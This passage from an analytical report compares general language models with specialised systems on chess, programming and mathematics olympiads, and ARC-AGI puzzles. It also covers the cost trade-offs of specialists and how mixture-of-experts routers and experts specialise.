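where *N* is the scale and each *L* is a loss. Suppose that a general model's loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5 as it grows. If the specialist's loss falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the same range, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the gap grows to 0.3. The general model's curve is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which kind of model will be ahead.

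Rezaee searched for studies that scale a language model and a structurally matched specialist together and found none. The closest work, by Brehmer and co-authors, compared transformers with and without built-in symmetry on the motion of rigid bodies at different computing budgets, but neither kind of transformer was a language model.

Rezaee therefore proposes an experiment, which begins by varying the complexity of the task and keeping the scale fixed. Researchers would generate artificial problems whose rules they know exactly. One example would be lists of numbers where the answer depends on which numbers are present but not on their order. They would then compare three ways of supplying that fact:

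- a network whose design makes order irrelevant
- a language model with a written statement that order is irrelevant
- a language model with worked examples that show it

All three would receive the same information and the same number of examples. Besides the loss, the researchers would measure how much the answer changes when they rearrange the input *x*:

max |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*π*(*x*))|, taken over every rearrangement *π*

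If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 for one order and 0.6 for another, its score is at least 0.3. The specialist would score exactly zero. The researchers would repeat this test with increasingly complex rules, such as those that depend on pairs or triples of numbers. Rezaee expects the specialist's lead to grow with complexity, and accepts that a flat or irregular gap would count against that prediction.

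The experiment would be worth running, but it favours the specialist because its designers know the exact rule. Someone predicting which patients will return to hospital doesn't know which symmetries the problem has, and a wrong guess can make a specialist worse. The first version would also not show whether a larger language model closes the gap. In related theoretical work, Kozachinskiy and co-authors proved that a transformer with a single layer cannot combine two functions unless it is very large, while a modified one can. Practical language models have many layers, and nobody knows how much of the limitation applies to them.

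### Language models against chess engines

Chess ratings allow a rough but convincing comparison between general and specialist systems. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in its blitz list of 16 May. Language models' ratings vary a lot from test to test. *ChessBench* (2026), an analysis that Claude wrote in July from a leaderboard's figures, puts the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1149. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists the same model at 1869 on another leaderboard in April.

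For human comparison, *LLM CHESS* (2025) gives Magnus Carlsen's Chess.com rating as 2839 and the average user's as 611. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a Llama network, normally used as a language model, that researchers trained on chess and estimated to have a rating of 2630.

| Player | Rating | Where the rating comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17.1 on eight processors | 3792 | CCRL blitz list |
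| Magnus Carlsen | 2839 | Chess.com |
| Llama network trained on chess | about 2630 | Games against versions of Stockfish |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1869 | Leaderboard listed by Doroshenko |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1149 | *ChessBench* |
| Average Chess.com user | 611 | Chess.com |

LLM Chess' *Leaderboard* warns that ratings from different groups of players are not comparable, so small differences in this table are not meaningful, but the gap at the top is large. If two players' ratings differ by *d* points, the weaker one can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. Taken literally, the higher of Gemini's ratings implies that it would score about one point in 64,000 games against Stockfish. Even if the mismatch between the two scales exaggerated the gap by 1,000 points, Gemini would score about one point in 200 games.

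*ChessBench* attributes the weak play mainly to models losing track of the board and making illegal moves. The figures do not fit this explanation well. GPT-5.4 had the best record for legal play, with illegal moves in at most 8.5% of its games, but ranked fourth in playing strength. Gemini 3.1 Pro made more illegal moves and had the highest rating. Both leaderboards predate GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may do better.

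The Llama network is better evidence of why general language models are weak at chess. It has the same general architecture as a chatbot, and training on chess brought it to the level of a strong grandmaster. The weakness therefore has less to do with architecture than with what developers trained the models to do. Search also helps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites work in which a language model combined with search reached grandmaster level.

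Few customers need a chatbot that plays chess well, so these results may reflect a lack of effort by developers. They still count against the idea that a general model becomes superhuman at everything just by getting better overall. Machines have been better than people at chess since the 1990s, but the general models of mid-2026, playing without an engine, were still far weaker than Carlsen.

### When a small specialist is cheaper

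A specialist can perform very well with very little computation. CCRL gives each program the equivalent of two minutes per game, plus a second per move, on an ordinary desktop processor from 2013. A language model's arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so Mini-Enedina needs about 1/4,700 as much as the 175-billion-parameter model that Leitão Filho and colleagues contrast it with.

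But someone has to build the specialist first. If development costs *F*, each task costs *g* with the general model and *s* with the specialist, the specialist pays for itself after

*n* = *F*/(*g* − *s*)

tasks. Suppose that development costs $50,000, the general model costs 2 cents per task, and the specialist costs 0.1 cents. The specialist breaks even after about 2.6 million tasks. A bank that sorts millions of payments a month would get there quickly, while a small law firm might never do so.

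Accuracy can easily matter more than the price of computing. If the specialist makes one more mistake per hundred tasks than the general model and each mistake costs $1, the saving falls from 1.9 cents per task to 0.9, and it takes 5.6 million tasks to break even. If each mistake costs $2, the specialist never recovers its cost. If the specialist makes fewer mistakes, it saves more than 1.9 cents per task. The calculation leaves out maintenance, which was XCON's main problem, and the chance that the general model becomes cheaper before the specialist recovers its cost.

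*Position* (Singh, Bastos and Mulang', 2026) argues that companies overuse large language models for routine work. It recommends small models that only extract the relevant facts from a document or request, with databases and conventional programs doing the rest. The paper also proves that such a system can beat a small language model that has no access to the database. This is unsurprising, because if a customer's balance is equally likely to be either of two amounts, a model that cannot look it up will be wrong at least half the time, however large it is. A general model with access to the same database would not have this problem, so the proof supports giving models access to data but provides little evidence about specialisation.

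Their practical case is more convincing, because it applies to work with fixed rules, high volumes and a need for auditable records. They would still use a large general model, but in the background, to write the rules and data formats, while cheap components handle the daily traffic. If its rules are good enough, the large model would take over much of the work that made XCON so expensive to maintain.

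## Specialised and general systems tested on the same problems

Contests in programming, mathematics and abstract puzzles are a rough substitute for the scaling study that Rezaee could not find. In them, specialised and general systems have attempted the same problems under published scoring rules, though usually with different amounts of computing power and often months apart.

### OpenAI's specialist at the 2024 informatics olympiad

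Contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) write programs for six problems over two days. Each problem is worth 100 points and has several subtasks, so a slow or partial solution can still earn points. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and the best result on each subtask counts.

In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a specialised version of its general reasoning model o1. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's report on the project, describes two additions to o1. One was further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. The other was a harness that engineers designed for this kind of contest, which worked roughly like this:

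1. The harness split each problem into its subtasks and gave the model a separate description of each.
2. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for every subtask.
3. The model also wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. The harness kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, and collected 256 inputs per subtask.
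4. The harness ran the candidates on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs into the same cluster.
5. It ranked the clusters by their members' average score, which depended on a learned estimate of quality and on errors in the public and generated tests. Each submission from a cluster lowered that cluster's rank.
6. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask and taking the subtasks in turn.

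Clustering helps because correct programs all give the same outputs, while wrong ones often fail in different ways. If only 20 of the 10,000 candidates are correct, 50 random picks would include at least one correct program about 10% of the time. But if those 20 form one cluster and the harness ranks it highly, a single submission from that cluster is enough.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, placing it in the 49th percentile of contestants. Submissions chosen at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, the system would have scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the harness failed to select them.

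OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, the successor to o1. This time the engineers did not divide the problems into subtasks. They took 1,024 answers per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. The score was 395.64. During training, o3 had learned some of the techniques that engineers had built into the earlier harness. For example, it would write a slow but simple program to check the outputs of its faster solution.

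OpenAI concluded that these learned techniques had made the hand-built strategy unnecessary. That may be right, but the comparison does not isolate the strategy's effect. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, in a version with more reinforcement learning and newer training data (which still ended before the contest). o3 could have beaten o1-ioi just because it was better at programming, and the hand-built strategy might have raised its score further. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to run both models with both ways of choosing submissions.

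The same report has ratings from simulated contests on the website Codeforces, which show more clearly what each addition to o1 was worth:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full harness | 2214 |
| o3, early version | 2724 |

The extra training added 134 points and the harness added another 407, more than two-thirds of which came from the simple filter. o3 was rated 510 points higher still. By the usual rating formula, o1-ioi with both additions would finish ahead of o3 in about one contest in twenty.

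Hand-built selection can still help a general model a great deal. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) put gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose parameters OpenAI has published, into a harness much like that of o1-ioi. The model generated 5,000 candidate programs for each subtask of the IOI 2025 problems. The harness clustered them and had the model compare clusters in pairs to find the most promising. This method scored 446.75, above the gold threshold of 438.3, while random selection scored 300.10. Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning, which is close to the rule that worked for o3, scored only 277.36. That rule may therefore have worked for o3 because of how OpenAI trained it, so o3's result does not show that selection no longer matters.

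### NVIDIA's specialist at IOI 2026

The best result for a specialised system comes from NVIDIA, whose system scored 535.4 on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). The best human contestant scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12.

NVIDIA started from Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general model with 550 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate worked solutions to programming problems. It also built a harness called GenCorrect, which uses the contest's feedback. In each of five rounds, the model writes 200 candidate programs for a problem, and the harness submits ten that differ as much as possible. The model then receives the scores for each subtask and three of its earlier programs, and tries to improve on them. For the live run, NVIDIA increased the last round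 to 1,000 candidates.

NVIDIA ran the system itself, unofficially and without supervision from the olympiad. The system had the same time and submission limits as the students and no internet access, but it used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips at once. Ficek and colleagues accept that the resources were unequal. After the contest, they repeated the test five times with their standard harness. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72, so the changes made specifically for 2026 had no clear effect. The worst of the five runs would have finished just behind the best student.

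The result seems to favour specialised training less when the harness is removed. The table gives percentage scores for single attempts, without GenCorrect, at three sets of programming problems. ICPC is a contest for university teams, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of contest problems.

| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, general | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
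| Nemotron-3-Nano, specialised | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, general | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, specialised | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM 5.2, general | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

GLM 5.2, a general model from another developer, beat both specialised models on all three tests. The specialised models had also learned from worked solutions written by general models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the solutions for the versions in the table, and GLM 5.2 wrote those for the version that NVIDIA used live. The live version scored 59.4% on IOI 2025 in a single attempt, below GLM 5.2's 66.0%. But a model can outscore the one it learned from, as both specialised models did with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on LiveCodeBench Pro.

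On IOI 2025, specialised training raised the Ultra model's score from 273 points to 304, and the GenCorrect harness then raised it to 502. Most of the gain thus came from the harness and the computing power it used. For the live run, NVIDIA stored the model's parameters at lower precision, which cut the single-attempt score from 59.4% to 52.8% but let the model write 3.7 times as fast. NVIDIA evidently judged that the extra attempts were worth the drop in quality. GLM 5.2 might have scored higher still in the same harness, and testing it there would show how much the specialised training was worth.

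Specialised training made much more difference to the small model. Nemotron-3-Nano, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, more than doubled its single-attempt IOI score and overtook the general version of Ultra. It stayed slightly behind Ultra on the other two tests.

A related experiment shows that such a model may be weaker at other tasks. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the model underlying Nemotron-3-Nano on one subject after another. They used the best intermediate version in each subject as a teacher to repair skills that later training had damaged. With a harness, the resulting model scored 439.28 on IOI 2025, just enough for gold, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general model of about the same size, scored 348.6. But Qwen scored higher on a broad knowledge test (85.3% to 79.8%) and much higher on a test of customer-service tasks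 (81.2% to 58.9%).

Nemotron-Cascade 2's weaknesses compared with Qwen seem to come mostly from what its developers did not teach it, which is roughly how they explain them. The interference between tasks that Goldfeder and colleagues predict seems a less likely cause, because Nemotron-Cascade 2 beat Nemotron-3-Nano, which came from the same initial training, on nearly every test, including the customer-service one.

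### A general model with a small harness at AtCoder

OpenAI entered a less specialised system in the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Japan for some of the world's best programmers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described the entry as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, then the company's newest general model, in a small harness that increases test-time compute. The system had no internet access.

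In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. It made several failed attempts at two of the problems over the first two hours, and needed about three hours to solve one of them. Minaiev said that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

OpenAI also won the other division, in which contestants look for the best solution to an open-ended problem. A year earlier, its model had led that division for most of the ten-hour contest before Przemysław Dębiak overtook it. The organisers chose a problem for 2026 that was supposed to favour humans, but Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports Dębiak's guess that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score.

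The match was an exhibition at an event that OpenAI sponsored, and a small harness can still use enormous computing power. OpenAI has also stressed that it did not train its contest systems for each competition, but a model can get a lot of practice at contest programming without preparing for AtCoder specifically. At the 2025 ICPC finals, for example, GPT-5 solved eleven of the twelve problems and an experimental reasoning model solved the last. Both were general models, but OpenAI had been training its reasoning models on programming problems since o1.

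### Formal provers and general models at the mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind combined two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which solved four problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem and AlphaProof solved three others. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems.

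AlphaProof is a formal prover, meaning that it writes proofs in a language, Lean, that lets a computer check every step. It learned by searching for proofs and training on those that passed the check, much as AlphaZero learned from games against itself. The automatic check is a great advantage because it rejects even a long proof if one step is wrong, so the system doesn't learn from faulty arguments. The disadvantage is that somebody has to translate each problem into Lean first. Human experts translated the problems in 2024, and the systems then needed two to three days of computation.

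A year later, Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode of its general model that explores several solutions in parallel and combines them. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, which met the gold-medal standard. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the 4.5 hours allowed to students.

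Luong and Lockhart write that Google DeepMind gave this version extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving, a selection of high-quality solutions, and some general hints about olympiad problems, so this was not quite a general model beating specialists. The two systems also faced different problems, so a lead of one problem is weak evidence of which was stronger. The reductions in time and human help are better evidence of progress.

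The grading matters as much as the scores:

| System | Year | Points out of 42 | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | 28 | No official grading |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Tested later on the 2025 problems | 35 | One of its developers, with a language model for one problem |
| Models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 2026 | 42 | Company announcements |
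| Four models that an investor tested | 2026 | 42 | The investor |

The IMO officially confirmed that Deep Think's solutions were complete and correct, but it did not check the model or how Google DeepMind ran it. The developer who graded Nemotron-Cascade 2 had won an IMO gold medal, so he was well qualified but not independent.

The perfect scores of 2026 are less certain. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), a version of an AFP report, reports that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their models had answered everything correctly. Xiaohongshu said it had sent its solutions to the organisers for marking and that nobody had helped the model. The article contains no confirmation from the organisers.

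It also describes a separate test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. He reported perfect scores for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and for one from Axiom Math, a start-up that works on formal proofs. If his marking was right, general models and a specialised one both got perfect scores, so the olympiad can no longer show which approach is better. It also can't show that either is superhuman at olympiad mathematics, because seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores too.

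Formal provers may still be more useful in research, where nobody has a marking scheme and an error can stay hidden for years. Luong and Lockhart expect the two approaches to merge into systems that write fluently and verify their reasoning in a formal language.

### Static puzzles

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to resist preparation, so they should be a harder test for specialists than an olympiad. In ARC-AGI-2, the second version, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report by the organisation that runs the tests, each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public without training. The organisation hides the puzzles it uses for official scores, which makes them harder to train on.

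Purpose-built programs compete on these puzzles under strict limits on computing power. ARC Prize reported that the 2025 winner solved 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Systems without such limits scored much higher. Early in 2026, Johan Land led with 72.9%, using a system he had assembled from existing models. Days later, Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%.

Like Land's system, Google's Deep Think generates several lines of reasoning and combines them. Google had built part of the assembly into its product, so a better model had not simply made Land's assembly obsolete. By November 2026, the best score in ARC Prize's *Results* was 95.8%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

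### Puzzles that a system has to explore

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions this takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = min(1, (*h*/*a*)²)

Here *h* is the number of actions a good first-time human player needed, and *a* is the number the AI needed. If the person took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI scores 1%. If the AI needed 26% more actions than the person on every level, it would score about 63%. The formula doesn't count computation between actions, so it penalises trial and error in the game but not long reasoning.

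The harness has had huge effects on these scores, in both directions:

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hand-built, on a game the builders knew | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, on an unfamiliar game | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with memory of its earlier reasoning | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

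The results for Opus 4.6 are the clearest failure of specialisation in any of these contests. People had built their understanding of one game into the harness, which did not help the model in another. Without such knowledge built in, every leading model scored below 1% when ARC Prize introduced the test in March 2026.

The other harnesses contain no knowledge of the games and differ in what they let the model remember. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out its plan again each time. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. OpenAI's own account, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), reports that scores tripled, but an increase from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so the two figures may come from different sets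 of games.

Chollet accepted such settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he allows a harness to use general features that every customer can switch on, if the developer states the settings and the cost, but not to contain knowledge of the benchmark. This seems a sensible boundary between specialising for a task and giving a model a working memory.

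ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only the notes a model chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning and condenses long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best run cost $18,817 with the adapter and $26,098 without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

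Astra's Standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and its adapter score is closer to what a customer could get. Both come from a general model that was given no instructions about the games. With the adapter, the leading general models score close to the maximum. ARC Prize's list for November 2026 has GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. All three probably used the adapter, since Astra's Standard score had been much lower two months earlier.

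It is harder to say how general the underlying ability is. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format had become public and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on a genre of games, although his test cannot show whether Anthropic trained the model that way.

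Skill at one kind of puzzle also does not necessarily carry over to another. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The two scales are not comparable, but a person who could solve most of ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles would probably not fail almost completely at ARC-AGI-3's games. Success at the games does not guarantee progress on practical work either. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but only matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 53 on an index of programming tasks, and that users complained of odd questions and repeated steps in long tasks.

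### Does a stronger base model always catch up?

One possible summary of these contests is that specialising a base model improves it, but a stronger base model then overtakes the specialist. This happens when the new base model improves on the old one by more than specialisation did. On Codeforces, specialising o1 added 541 points, while o3 scored 1,051 points more than o1.

The programming results fit this well, because NVIDIA's specialised models outperformed their base models but did worse than GLM 5.2 in single attempts. The mathematics results fit only loosely, because Deep Think was not a later version of the model inside AlphaProof and had some specialised training. The static puzzle results fit if Deep Think counts as a single model.

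However, the pattern compares an old specialist with a newer general model. Developers can specialise the newer model too, and it will then score *b* + *g* plus some further gain. NVIDIA's figures suggest that this gain may shrink as base models improve, since specialised training added 27 percentage points to the small model's IOI score and only 5 to the large one's. But the small model had much more of this training, and higher-quality worked solutions raised the large model's gain to 14 points, so the difference may have little to do with how strong the base model was.

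If OpenAI's own tests are reliable, specialisation still brought a gain in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the general GPT-6.2 Astra passed legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2, and that Astra for Law, a version OpenAI configured for lawyers, scored higher still. A law firm choosing between products on the same day would still prefer the specialised one, at least if the price were similar.

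The pattern also does not hold for specialised systems that do not start from a language model. Chess engines have kept an enormous lead over several generations of general models, and nobody has shown a general model catching up with AlphaFold. Programming, mathematics and puzzle games are different because a computer can check the answers to most of their problems, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply, and because developers compete publicly for high scores. The report on GLM 5.2's model family is subtitled "from vibe coding to agentic engineering", so programming was plainly a priority for its developers.

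The general models that overtook specialists had therefore usually been trained heavily in the specialists' fields. Their success shows that one model can perform at a very high level in several such fields. It is much weaker evidence that broad training alone would have been enough. A general model is less likely to catch up with specialists in a field where its developers see no reason to train it.

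## Specialised parts inside a single model

A general model that overtakes specialists may itself contain specialised parts. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this when they make an exception for a model that folds both proteins and laundry. Many language models appear to have specialised parts by design. They use a mixture of experts, in which each token activates only a few of many parallel sub-networks.

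### How a router picks experts

A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block lets every token draw on other tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward block with several parallel ones, the experts, and adds a router. For each token, the layer works like this:

1. The token arrives as a list of numbers, **x**. The router multiplies it by a table of learned weights, which gives a score *hᵢ* for each expert.
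2. The router turns the scores into probabilities, *pᵢ* = e^*hᵢ* / Σ e^*hⱼ*.
3. It picks the *k* experts with the highest probabilities. The other experts do no calculation.
4. The layer's output is the weighted sum Σ *pᵢ* · *Eᵢ*(**x**) over the chosen experts, where *Eᵢ*(**x**) is the output of expert *i*.

Suppose a layer has four experts and *k* = 2:

| Expert | Score | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
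| A | 2 | 0.644 | (5, 0) |
| B | 1 | 0.237 | (0, 10) |
| C | 0 | 0.087 | not calculated |
| D | −1 | 0.032 | not calculated |

The result is 0.644 × (5, 0) + 0.237 × (0, 10) = (3.22, 2.37). Some models first rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1, which gives (3.66, 2.69). Running two experts takes half the computation of running all four. The router selects experts separately for each token at every layer, so neighbouring words can go to different experts.

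Without a correction, training tends to send everything to a few experts. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, explain why. A part that responds slightly more strongly at first receives more examples, so it learns more and attracts still more examples. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give the standard form:

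penalty = *n* · Σ *fᵢ* · *Pᵢ*

Here *n* is the number of experts, *fᵢ* is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *Pᵢ* is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. If every token had the scores in the example, the penalty would be 4 × (0.644 + 0.237) = 3.52. If the router used all four experts equally, each *fᵢ* would be 0.5 and each *Pᵢ* 0.25, and the penalty would be 2.

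*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) mainly uses another method, which adds a small bias to the scores of neglected experts. Adding 0.2 to expert C's probability would lift it above expert B. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs get.

### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes. Its total parameters are all those the computer has to store, and its active parameters are those it uses to process one token.

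| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 | 3 | 9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 | 0.85 | 5% |
| OLMoE | 7 | 1 | 14% |

Developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish these figures.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure the saving in *Towards Greater Leverage* by dividing the compute that a dense model needs to reach a given loss by the compute that a mixture of experts needs. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. They trained over 300 models and found that the saving grows as the share of active experts falls and as the training budget grows. Their formula predicted a saving of more than sevenfold for a design like Ling-mini-beta. They then trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion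 tokens, and Ling-mini-beta did slightly better.

This is a large saving in arithmetic, but Ling-mini-beta takes up nearly three times as much memory as the dense model. Savings can be much smaller with other designs and budgets. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a calculated example of a 40% saving at 10²⁰ operations, a hundredth of the budget for which Tian and colleagues made their prediction.

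The advantage is less certain to keep growing with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses when adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents. In that case, the saving would remain a fixed multiple at any budget.

Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon found no ideal share of inactive parameters when they considered only the amount of arithmetic. With that amount fixed, their fitted loss kept falling as the inactive share rose to about 98%, the limit of their data. Hardware did constrain sparsity, because very sparse models need more memory and more time to move tokens between chips. With four servers for five days, designs with more than 96% of their parameters inactive could not finish the planned training. A less sparse design that used the same servers more efficiently had a predicted loss 0.031 lower.

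These studies show that a network can store much more than it uses for any one token, but not that the experts specialise by subject.

### What the experts specialise in

Experts do not seem to divide the work by subject, with one for medicine and another for law. The developers of Mixtral, an early open model of this type, looked for such a division in 2024 and wrote that they "do not observe obvious patterns in the assignment of experts" by topic. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that a model uses whatever the subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) concludes that experts carry out narrow linguistic and semantic tasks rather than specialising in broad fields.

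*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) is the most direct test of the idea. It compares the hypothesis that each expert covers one coherent field with the hypothesis that each covers a mixture of small, unrelated topics. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. One feature might be active on names of diseases, and another on closing brackets in computer code.

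For each expert, researchers took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature in words, and a program sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 features would all fall into one group if the expert covered a single field, and into 16.6 groups on average if they were selected at random. The actual averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 for OLMoE.

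Experts therefore have some theme, but the topics that each one responds to are closer to a random assortment than to a single subject. One expert responded to both instructions in the programming language C and herbs and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components. These averages come from one layer in each of two fairly small models, so larger models might differ.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for such odd combinations:

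- Recipes and C programs rarely appear in the same text, so one expert can handle both with little risk of confusing them.
- Load balancing discourages division by subject. If a batch of training text contains only a few subjects, using all the experts equally means spreading each subject across many of them.

They also tested whether people could make sense of the routing. A language model read a description of each expert and predicted whether the router would use it on new text. Descriptions based on the features scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, where 1 is perfect and always answering yes would score 0.26. Lists of the words that most often went to an expert scored 0.30. Even the better descriptions leave much of the routing unexplained, perhaps partly because experts work in groups. A layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts and uses four at a time, so it can form 35,960 groups, and a group may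 have a clearer role than any of its members.

Specialisation by subject is easier to find in individual neurons than in whole experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at neurons inside the experts of six models. For each of nine kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds.

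The neurons for one subject were spread unevenly over mixed experts. Between 13% and 23% of experts held most of the neurons that were important for only that subject. As a group, these experts handled a larger share of their own subject's tokens than of other subjects' tokens, by 4 to 26 percentage points. This explains how some researchers could find signs of specialisation by subject while others saw no clear boundaries.

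However, Zhou and colleagues chose the nine categories themselves, so their results do not show that a model naturally divides the world into those categories. The neurons selected also depended on question format as well as subject. Multiple-choice questions and written answers on the same content shared only about 35% of their selected neurons.

### Making the divisions match subjects

An ordinary mixture-of-experts model is not very modular, because its experts work poorly without one another. When Wang and colleagues trained one with 128 experts per layer and then kept only the quarter most relevant to a given field, its scores in that field fell by about 10 percentage points.

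They also trained a second model, EMO, with one change. During training, all the tokens in a document had to share a limited pool of experts that the router chose for that document. Because most documents stick to one subject, groups of experts came to specialise in fields such as mathematics or code, even though nobody had labelled the documents by subject. Keeping only a quarter of the experts now lowered the score by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. Wang and colleagues had to balance the load over many documents, because balancing it over a few would have spread each document's tokens across all the experts again.

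Wang and colleagues say that the complete EMO matches the ordinary model, though its average score was about 1 point lower. It scored slightly lower on four of the five groups of tests and slightly higher on the fifth. Both models were small, with 1 billion active parameters, and solved only 12–14% of a set of school mathematics problems.

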